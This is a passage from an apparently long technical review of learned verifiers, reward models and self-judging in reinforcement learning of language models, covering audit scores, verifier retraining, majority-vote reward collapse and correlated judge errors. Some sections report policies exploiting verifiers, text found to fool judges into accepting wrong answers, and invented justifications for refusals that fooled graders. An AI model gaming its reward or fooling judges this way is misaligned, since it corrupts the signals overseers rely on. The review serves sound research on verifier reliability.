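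A low AUC can also come from a checker that has failed completely. Cieślak and Łubiński trained a different kind of generator, an autoencoder, to produce engine designs that the feasibility checker scored highly, without limiting the range of its outputs. The checker gave the autoencoder's designs a 99.99% chance of being feasible, but only 1.8% were.

The same averaging applies to a verifier that should catch every kind of error. Suppose it separates successes from careless mistakes with an AUC of 0.95 and from subtle ones with an AUC of 0.60. If 80% of the failures are careless and the rest are subtle, its overall AUC is 0.88. If training removes most of the careless mistakes, so that 80% of the failures are now subtle, the overall AUC falls to 0.67. As with the format checker, the verifier is no worse at detecting either kind of error. But this verifier is meant to catch subtle mistakes,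 so the lower score reflects a real weakness that was harder to see when most failures were careless.

A verifier can also score worse because the policy has started to solve harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If a policy learned to solve more hard problems, the verifier would therefore reject a larger share of its correct answers, even if the rejection rate at each level of difficulty stayed the same.

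### When the worse checker scores higher

The formula also shows when an audit against full success will rank two checkers in the wrong order. Suppose one checker has the better own-failure separation and the other has the better cross separation, because its scores happen to carry some information about M. The second checker has the higher AUC when

q > own-failure gap ÷ (own-failure gap + cross gap)

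On one set of engine designs, the learned checker had an own-failure separation of 0.966 and a cross separation of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a perfect checker. It was 0.034 lower on the first and 0.019 higher on the second, so it has the higher AUC when q is above 0.034 ÷ (0.034 + 0.019) = 0.64. The actual q was 0.97, and the learned checker's AUC was 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the perfect checker. On GSM8K the learned checker's cross separation was below 0.5, so the perfect checker had the higher AUC at every value of q.

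In the engine result, the winning checker was nearly perfect and won only narrowly. The reversal was much larger in an experiment on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions. F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude. A checker trained only to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 at that task but scored 0.44 when audited against both conditions. Adding a gratitude score to it lowered its AUC for annoyance to 0.57 but raised its audit score to 0.68. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions after seeing the data, to demonstrate the effect, so the result does not show how common such reversals are.

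Whatever the mix of failures, the checker with the highest possible audit score is one that predicts full success, but it may not be the best component to use. On the trained policy's engine designs, a single classifier trained to predict full success achieved 52% of the available best-of-16 improvement, while separate checkers for feasibility and mass achieved 94%.

### Retraining that damages a good checker

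A developer who sees the AUC fall may collect new outputs and retrain the verifier on them. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a benchmark in which language models design software for processing heart recordings (ECGs). Under F, the software had to work within fixed limits on delay, computation and memory.

The experiment used two policies, one from the Llama family and one from the Phi family. Each policy had two checkers trained on its outputs, one a small neural network and the other built from decision trees. All four checkers recognised violations of the limits perfectly. Training the policies with DPO then made violations scarce. Among problems that a policy sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the share with no violations rose from 13% to 100% for Llama, and from 36% to between 64% and 72% for Phi, depending on the run.

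Next they retrained each checker in one of three ways on the trained policies' outputs. The table shows how well the retrained checkers separated valid software from violations among the original policy's outputs.

| Checker | Llama, neural network | Llama, trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained with labels for full success | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
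| Retrained with labels for F | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Retrained with labels for F, with old outputs added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on labels for full success made every checker worse. These labels count software that meets the limits but fails for another reason as a failure, so the checker learns M instead of F. Labels for F avoid this problem, but one checker trained on them still lost much of its accuracy because the new outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of the original policy's outputs prevented the loss.

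Retraining the checkers on full success also made selection worse. When the retrained checkers filtered outputs for best-of-16, the share of selected outputs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 points, and the success rate fell by 2 to 6 points. A rule to retrain this way whenever the AUC fell by 0.05 would have led to retraining all four checkers, although nothing was wrong with any of them. Testing F directly on the original outputs would have avoided this, since a rule based on that test would not have called for any retraining.

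The checkers in these experiments were small. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a large language model as a verifier or use a retrained checker in online reinforcement learning. The heart-recording results come from one benchmark with a condition that a program can measure exactly. A language model that judges something vaguer, such as whether an answer is considerate, might lose more or less when retrained. Cieślak and Łubiński also don't claim that any existing system follows this exact cycle of auditing and retraining.

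Five of the six predictions registered before the main experiment held. A pilot had informed three of the six. The failed prediction was that retraining on full success would raise the audit score of both Phi checkers by at least 0.05. The score rose by 0.042 for one and fell by 0.012 for the other. The retraining therefore harmed the checkers without reliably raising the audit score, which had been the reason for retraining them.

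### Evidence of real decline

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a fixed learned verifier also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. They call this only a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a reference, because the main evidence comes from a verifier that used no references and was tested outside reinforcement learning.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), which introduced the PRIME method, provides the most direct evidence from a training run. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model for maths and programming. Its reward came from a rule-based checker of final results and a process reward model, which scores a solution piece by piece.

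The experimenters first trained a process reward model on 500,000 examples written by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. During reinforcement learning, they paired the policy's right and wrong solutions and measured how often the reward model scored the right one higher. Its accuracy started high and gradually fell when they left it frozen, but rose when they updated it at every step on the policy's latest solutions. The frozen model's accuracy probably fell because the policy's outputs had become unfamiliar to it or because the policy had learned to exploit it. If the remaining errors had instead become too subtle for this kind of model to detect, updating it should not have helped so much. The comparison is imperfect because each reward model trained its own policy and so scored different solutions.

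Initial accuracy also poorly predicted which reward model would train the best policy. A reward model with no previous training as a judge, which initially scored every solution zero, produced a better policy than the one trained on 500,000 examples, provided both were updated during the run. The experimenters suggest that the first model did better because it started as a copy of the policy and learned only from the policy's own solutions.

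In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can judge newer models' answers. They divided nine open models from 2024 and early 2025 into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. They trained three judges, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from a pair by the same model. They trained each judge separately with three methods, which gave nine comparisons. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer with the pair shown in both orders.

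Judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on strong models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The answers' unfamiliarity explains the decline here better than their difficulty does. In eight of the nine comparisons, judges trained on strong models' answers were more accurate on those answers than on weak models' answers. If the strong models' mistakes were simply harder to detect, these judges should have found them harder too. The pairing may have contributed to this result, since every pair came from a question that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, which excludes the problems where a strong model always fails. The experiment also compares different models, and a single policy may change less during training than one generation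 of models differs from the next.

### A verifier that held up during training

*VeriCUA* provides a case with no clear decline. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Screenshots may not show whether an agent has saved a file, so the verifier can inspect the computer after the agent finishes. A 4-billion-parameter judge decides what to inspect and when to stop, and a separate model carries out the inspection.

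The frozen judge's verdicts served as the reward for training a policy of the same size as the judge on desktop tasks. For comparison, a second policy trained on verdicts from an off-the-shelf version of the judge, which had been given instructions but no further training. Programs that checked the computer's final state supplied the correct verdicts.

| | Instructed judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
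| Accuracy on a fixed test | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy during policy training | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| Successes wrongly rejected during policy training | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Tasks the policy solved in four attempts, out of 280 | 128 | 132 |

The trained judge was about as accurate during policy training as on the fixed test. Its lead over the instructed judge was 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second, which could mean that the trained judge became slightly less accurate or that the instructed one improved. The two judges ranked in the same order on the fixed test, but the gap was 8.3 points there, compared with 3.6 during training.

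This was a mild test of whether a verifier stays accurate as the policy improves. The policy solved 123 of the 280 tasks before training and 132 after training with the better judge, so it changed much less than the GSM8K policy did. The judge had also been trained on attempts by the starting policy, so the outputs it scored resembled its training data. The policy trained with the better judge solved four more tasks than the other policy, which is too small a difference to show that the better judge trained a better policy.

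### Finding the cause before making a repair

To find out why a verifier's score has fallen, Cieślak and Łubiński recommend labelling the cause of each failure in a sample of the policy's latest outputs and measuring the verifier's accuracy on each kind of failure. If its accuracy on each kind is steady, a change in the mix of failures explains the lower overall score. If accuracy falls within a kind, the verifier is worse at judging the new outputs. Retraining it on some of them and testing it on others would help show whether they were unfamiliar or too hard.

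Labelling becomes expensive when the policy has nearly stopped making the error in question. Finding 50 format errors takes about 63 labelled failures when q is 0.2, but nearly 1,700 when q is 0.97. A cheaper method is to add old failures in known proportions to make two test sets with different values of q. If A₁ and A₂ are the checker's AUCs on the two sets, then

own-failure separation = (q₂ × A₁ − q₁ × A₂) ÷ (q₂ − q₁)

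In the earlier example of a perfect checker, the AUC was 0.90 at a q of 0.2 and 0.55 at a q of 0.9. The formula correctly gives (0.9 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.55) ÷ 0.7 = 1. But it works only if the failures of each kind are equally easy to recognise in both sets, so a developer can't just compare outputs from the beginning and end of training. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's tests, own-failure separation fell from 0.97 to 0.82 on a new set of outputs, so a changed mix and a real decline can occur together.

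If retraining is needed, the choice of examples matters as well as their number. In the GoEmotions experiment, a checker trained on data with only eight examples of annoyance detected it with an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised this to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of annoyance raised it to 0.606. The checker trained on all the data reached 0.679.

### Keeping a verifier up to date

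PRIME updates the reward model at every step, which needs little extra labelling because the rule-based checker has already marked every solution for training the policy. The policy trained with the learned reward model still did better than one trained on the marks alone, averaging 41.0% rather than 36.9% on seven maths and programming benchmarks after 240 steps. But a reward model updated only on the current policy's outputs could get worse at scoring outputs that the policy no longer writes. This may not matter while that policy is training, but it would if the developer later used the reward model with a different policy.

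Singh and colleagues measured this forgetting. On weak models' answers, judges trained only on strong models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak models' answers. Training on weak models' answers first and then on strong models' answers gave a better balance of performance on the two groups. A developer who needs a judge for both old and new models can therefore continue training an existing judge instead of training a new one only on new models' answers.

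Constantly updating the judge is impractical for tasks without an answer key, because they need human labels. In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe VeriFine, a system that uses human help only when the judge appears to be limiting the policy. They tested it on a driving model that explains what it sees and what it plans to do. Claude Opus 5, a large model, scored these explanations against a rubric. A 2-billion-parameter judge, fast enough to serve as the reward, was trained to reproduce those scores.

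VeriFine uses a second, fixed judge that compares the policy's explanations with human-written ones. It consults human experts when the policy stops improving according to the fixed judge, or when the training judge's scores rise without a matching rise in the fixed judge's. The experts score some of the policy's recent outputs, and an AI agent revises the rubric to match their scores more closely. The experts can also correct their own scores if discussion of a disputed case changes their minds. The system accepts a revised rubric only if it improves agreement on the new cases without substantially reducing it on earlier ones.

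The first version of the small judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenes. On difficult scenes collected after the policy had improved, such as pedestrians entering the car's lane, the correlation was only 0.07. After one update, it rose to 0.74. The drop probably overstates the judge's decline on typical outputs, because the system deliberately looks for cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent. The recovery shows that a model of this size could learn to assess the difficult scenes.

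The updates also improved the policies. Zhou and colleagues used each version of the judge to train a new policy, with the same starting model and the same amount of training each time. The table shows the policies' scores from the fixed judge, on a scale of 0 to 100. The starting model scored 60.6.

| Training judge | Randomly chosen training scenes | Scenes chosen with the judge's help |
|---|---|---|
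| First version | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Second version | 65.3 | 70.6 |
| Third version | 68.5 | 71.6 |

The column for random scenes is the better test of the judge as a reward model, because the judge did not also choose the training data. The policy ended up slightly worse than the starting model with the first version of the judge, but gained 8 points with the third. Letting the judge choose scenes helped most when its scores were least reliable, adding 8.6 points with the first version and 3.1 with the third.

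The fixed judge makes these policies comparable, but it is no more accurate than the final training judge it is supposed to check. Both had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. The fixed judge also compares each explanation with a single human-written one, so it may score a policy too low for finding a different but equally safe plan.

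## Using one model as both generator and judge

When the policy judges its own outputs, developers need only one model in memory and don't have to keep a second one up to date. A separate reward model usually stays fixed during training, and *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "an ever-stronger player is judged by a fixed referee". A policy that judges itself may become a better judge as it improves.

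A generator and a judge with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. A model that miscounts the divisors of 360 as 6 is likely to accept 6 when it checks the answer. Training on such verdicts can make the mistake more common.

### How shared mistakes cancel the benefit of checking

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 80 right. A judge also solves each problem, and accepts the model's answer if the two answers match. The table compares two judges that each solve 80 of the problems.

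The separate judge is a different model whose mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. It solves 64 of the 80 problems that the generator solved and 16 of the 20 that the generator failed. It gives the same wrong answer as the generator on two of the other four. When the generator acts as its own judge, it solves the same 80 problems and repeats 18 of its 20 wrong answers.

| | Separate judge | Generator as judge |
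|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Verdict accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Precision | 97% | 82% |
| Verifier gain | 17 points | 2 points |

The two judges solve problems equally well and give equally accurate verdicts, but only the separate one is very useful. It errs mostly by rejecting right answers, so more samples are needed. When the generator is the judge, all of its errors come from accepting wrong answers. The separate judge would also give a clearer training signal, because its J (the average reward of right answers minus that of wrong ones) is 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the generator.

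Real models do not always give the same answer to the same problem. If a model solves a problem on only some attempts, a second attempt can expose a failed first one. Self-checking helps least on problems where the model makes the same mistake every time, and resampling cannot solve those either.

In several of the experiments described earlier, judges were too lenient towards their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to reason, and found that this training reduced the gain from models checking their own work but increased the gain from checking the work of other model families.

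A judge's own writing can also contain text that fools it. Gupta and Joshi describe a search of each judge's likely outputs for short pieces of text that would make it accept wrong answers. The text found this way raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though that figure is an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled Llama-based judges 28–58% of the time, and judges based on Qwen or Gemma at most 23%. A policy that starts as a copy of its judge probably writes such text occasionally, and policy gradient can then reinforce it.

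### Frozen copies, updated judges and votes

The simplest way to use one model in both roles is to keep a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The copy has the starting policy's blind spots, but it cannot become more lenient during training. Command R7B apparently did become more lenient when its current version was the judge.

If the judge instead changes with the policy, it can improve, but it can also get worse unless training rewards good verdicts. In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model scores several of its own answers, learns to favour the ones it scored highly, and repeats the process with its updated weights. According to *URPO*, these rounds often improve the model's judging too, but judging can lag behind generation, and progress then levels off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried to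 fix this by adding a third role, in which the model assesses its own judgments. This trains judging directly, but the assessor may miss the same errors as the judge.

Other methods do not ask for a verdict. They reward an output for matching the most common answer among the policy's samples, or for having a high probability under the policy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call these intrinsic rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

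### What happens when agreement is the reward

In the earlier example, the policy writes ten solutions to the problem about 360, and three reach the right answer, 24. If five of the wrong solutions answer 6 and the other two give different answers, the majority vote is 6, so the solutions that answer 6 earn a reward of 1 and the right ones earn 0.

He and colleagues show that the best policy for a fixed majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1 ÷ λ), where λ is the price of moving away from the current policy. With λ = 1, three such updates would have this effect:

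| | Start | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions ending in 6, which earn the reward | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Solutions ending in 24 | 30% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Solutions that get the reward they deserve | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

The average reward nearly doubles while the rewards become almost entirely wrong. Real training steps move the policy only part of this distance, but in the same direction. If the correct answer, 24, had been the most common, the same process would have made the policy right almost every time.

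The main experiment followed this pattern on a large scale. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, with majority vote as the reward. At first the policy did at least as well as one trained with the answer key. Then the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the policy's benchmark scores both fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

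Rewards based on confidence failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Voting over more samples made training less stable. With eight or fewer samples per problem, training stayed stable for a full pass through the data, but it collapsed within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32. More samples identify the policy's most likely answer more reliably, but that answer can still be wrong. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base also collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version.

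He et al. explain the collapse as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the policy already prefers. They prove that if the majority answer to a problem never changes, the policy ends up giving that answer every time. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward, and its top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three.

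But sharpening alone cannot explain a total collapse. If every majority answer stayed the same, the policy's final accuracy would equal the initial accuracy of its majority vote, which is usually higher than its accuracy on single answers. In some runs, including one with Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of the rewards fell almost to zero. Those policies must have stopped giving majority answers that were originally correct.

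After training, a model's single answers can also be more accurate than its initial majority vote. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. After training on the same problems with majority vote as the reward, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. This result calls for caution because random rewards also raised this model's score on another maths benchmark.

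The theorem treats each problem separately, while a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one problem therefore changes the answers to others. In a small test, He and colleagues took six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained the policy on them one at a time. The policy still learned to solve two other problems it had failed before.

This may be why the amount of data matters so much. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Measured by KL divergence, the policy trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Even when almost all the 32 majority answers were wrong, the policy improved on two separate benchmarks. With so few problems, the policy can apparently memorise wrong answers without changing how it solves other problems.

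Reward accuracy also depends on the starting model. A Qwen2.5 model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout training, while that of a plain Qwen2.5-1.5B fell close to zero by step 200. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also improved more when trained with correct answers. A short training run with majority vote could therefore help a developer choose a model to train, even if the policy from that run is useless.

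### Asking the model for a verdict

When a model judges its own answers, it can add information that a vote among those answers lacks, because it may do a calculation while checking that it did not do while solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, whereas the player has to search for the right one.

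He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as its reward. Both learned to solve many more new puzzles than when trained with a confidence reward. The accuracy of the verdicts dropped around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. It then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true success rate kept rising. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, while the instruction-tuned model learned with both.

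He et al. class these verdicts as an external reward and argue that external rewards stay reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but a model's verdict on its own expression can change with every update. The experiment is better evidence that self-judging works when checking is very easy.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) combines voting among a model's solutions with the model's own checks of them. It uses test-time training, which adapts a model to the test problems without using the answers. The method measures the model's confidence on a problem by the share of its solutions that give the most common answer. When confidence was low, having the model check the leading candidates picked the right answer up to 5 points more often than voting did. At medium and high confidence, checking added almost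 nothing.

The method therefore treats problems differently:

- At low confidence, the model checks its most common answers and trains on the best one. If none passes, it skips the problem.
- At medium confidence, the model trains on the majority answer without checking.
- At high confidence, the model trains on the majority answer and also practises judging, with the majority answer as the key. Solutions of unusual length earn a small bonus, to keep the model from settling on one way of solving.

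Compared with majority vote alone, the method raised the accuracy of single answers by an average of 9.8 points on six benchmarks. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose by 18.7 points. These gains also reflect the length bonus and a changed training objective, so they do not isolate the effect of checking. The method has little protection against confident mistakes. If most solutions share one wrong answer, the model trains on that answer and learns to accept it when judging.

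### Anchoring the judge with trusted labels

In *URPO*, a model learned to judge from human and AI preferences while it learned to generate. The training mixed preference data and open-ended requests with maths and programming problems whose answers a program could check. On the preference data, the model scored a set of answers and earned a reward equal to the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the trusted ranking. For each open-ended request, it wrote eight answers, scored them together, and used its own scores as the reward. Training included these requests only after 100 steps, so that the model could first learn to judge.

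Using one model as both generator and judge produced a better policy than training with a separate reward model when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 44.8 versus 42.2 on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers to everyday requests, and averaged 35.7 versus 32.7 on maths. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 2.5 points higher on AlpacaEval but no higher on maths.

The paper also reports that the combined model became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench compared with 83.55. But the model that scored 85.15 had trained without open-ended requests, so it had never rewarded its own answers. It was also a much worse policy than the best combined model, with 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The judging scores for different training mixtures show where the skill came from:

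| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored requests | 62.4 |
| Preference data and self-scored requests | 84.7 |
| Preference data and checkable problems | 85.2 |
| Preference data only (separate reward model) | 83.6 |

The model remained a poor judge without preference data, and adding either of the other kinds of data to the preference data raised the score by only 1 or 2 points. One model can therefore learn both to generate and to judge, but this experiment gives little reason to think it can learn to judge from its own scores.

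Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters, trained for tasks such as web search and tool use. When the policy stops improving, Meituan adds a training phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts. The phase focuses on hard cases, and Meituan adjusts how much each verdict counts based on the quality of the attempt, to discourage shortcuts. Meituan reports faster learning and better results but gives no figures for the effect of this phase. It trains judging separately because it has observed that models capable of good work often cannot reliably tell whether that work is correct.

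Mathematical proofs are a harder case because they have no short final answer to compare with a key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade proofs and used it to reward a model for writing them. He et al. cite this as support for self-verification, though they note that their own method differs. DeepSeek's success does not show that a model could reward itself in the same way without being trained to grade proofs.

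### Whether the judge must be stronger than the policy

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues compared a policy's own verdicts with those of other judges. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems whose answers are too complicated for a simple program to check. The judges did not see reference answers. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

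| Judge | Relation to the policy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Other family | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Same model | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | Same model | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Other family, much larger | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same family, larger | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | Same family, larger | 43.4% |

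Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a large gap in ability between judge and policy is "essential". Their results support a weaker claim, because the policy improved by 3.6 points with a judge its own size. That judge was right only 57% of the time on a separate test, not much better than guessing. Training with Llama's verdicts added only half a point, so the training procedure alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. A run with random rewards would show how much the verdicts contributed.

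A stronger judge helped more. Training the judges on the policy's own outputs, labelled by GPT-OSS-120B, raised the 32B judge's accuracy from 70% to 81% but left the 1.7B judge at 57%. The smaller model may have been too weak to learn to judge these problems. Even the larger judge's 11-point gain in accuracy improved the policy by only 1.5 points, which could be noise on benchmarks this small.

The source of the training outputs also mattered. Two other versions of the 32B judge were trained, one on outputs from a weaker Llama model and the other on outputs from Qwen3-8B, which is stronger than the policy. Both became more accurate on the kind of output they were trained on, but neither produced a better policy. This agrees with the evidence for updating a verifier with the policy's recent outputs.

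Self-judging looked stronger on open-ended requests. Qwen3-1.7B compared its own answers in pairs, and training on these comparisons raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 39.2% to 49.2%. The best result with a separate reward model was 47.2%, using a Skywork model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. However, language models also graded the AlpacaEval answers, and a policy can learn tricks that work on several judges. In an earlier experiment, invented justifications for refusals worked this way.

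### Why another family is only a partial remedy

Judges from other model families had mixed results in the same experiment. Llama-3.1-8B was a worse judge for Qwen3-1.7B than Qwen3-1.7B itself, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the smaller Qwen3-32B. Having different blind spots did not make up for being a weaker judge of these problems.

Different families also share many mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

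effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges wrongly labelled about half of the 51 items as contradictions, which suggests a common bias. Hard or mislabelled items can also make judges fail together, so the correlation probably overstates how similarly the judges reason.

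*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of ten open models judging 1,133 RewardBench pairs had an average correlation of 0.21, making the ten models worth 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the same calculation, the two Qwen judges are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and two different models are worth about 1.6.

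These experiments measure whether judges fail on the same items, not whether a judge accepts its own mistakes, so they do not contradict the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found when models judged models from other families. They do show that a panel of models can be unanimously wrong, which makes adding judges a poor substitute for a few trusted labels.

### Comparing the remedies

The evidence is strongest for training the judge on trusted labels. In *URPO*, the judge was poor without them and good with them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training on verdicts marked against an answer key improved the judging of all three models. The trained 1.7B judge in *RLLM* failed, which shows that labels may not help if the model is too weak for the problems.

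It is less clear how few labels are enough. Preference data made up a third of *URPO*'s balanced mixture, a substantial share. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, preventing a collapse required a perfect checker much more often than preventing a stall did. A developer may therefore need more trusted labels when the policy has found a mistake that spreads to every problem.

Giving the judge a reference answer is another way to use trusted information. When Whitehouse and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B reference answers for judging its own outputs, the policy's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 40.7%. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge with the same references gave only slightly higher accuracy, 41.2%. For the 32B judge, references raised verdict accuracy by 16 points but did not improve the policy. References therefore seem most useful when the judge could not have solved the problem itself,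 though the differences between these policies are small.

Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge prevents the judge from becoming more lenient during training, and needs few more resources than a judge that changes with the policy. But it doesn't correct the mistakes the model makes at the start, and the policy may learn to exploit the frozen judge in a longer run. A judge from another model family can catch some of those mistakes if it is good enough at the task. The *RLLM* results suggest that a judge's capability should take priority over whether it comes from a different family.

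### When one model is enough

Using one model as both generator and judge is most likely to be adequate when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in Countdown, or when the model's judgments are trained on trusted labels throughout. It can also be reasonable for brief training on a small set of problems, where even wrong majority votes did little damage. Switching to a separate judge could make the policy worse if the only ones available are weaker than the policy.

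Developers can test a self-judge before relying on it by labelling some of the policy's outputs and measuring what share of the wrong ones the judge accepts. If the policy is right 80% of the time, 200 labelled outputs would include about 40 wrong ones. A measured false positive rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a judge that catches half of the mistakes from one that accepts nearly all of them. Developers should repeat the test during training, because both the judge and the policy's mistakes can change.

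Self-judging is hardest to justify for long training runs on large sets of difficult problems without labels. In these runs, the model is likely to make confident mistakes that neither a vote among its answers nor its own judgment will reliably catch.
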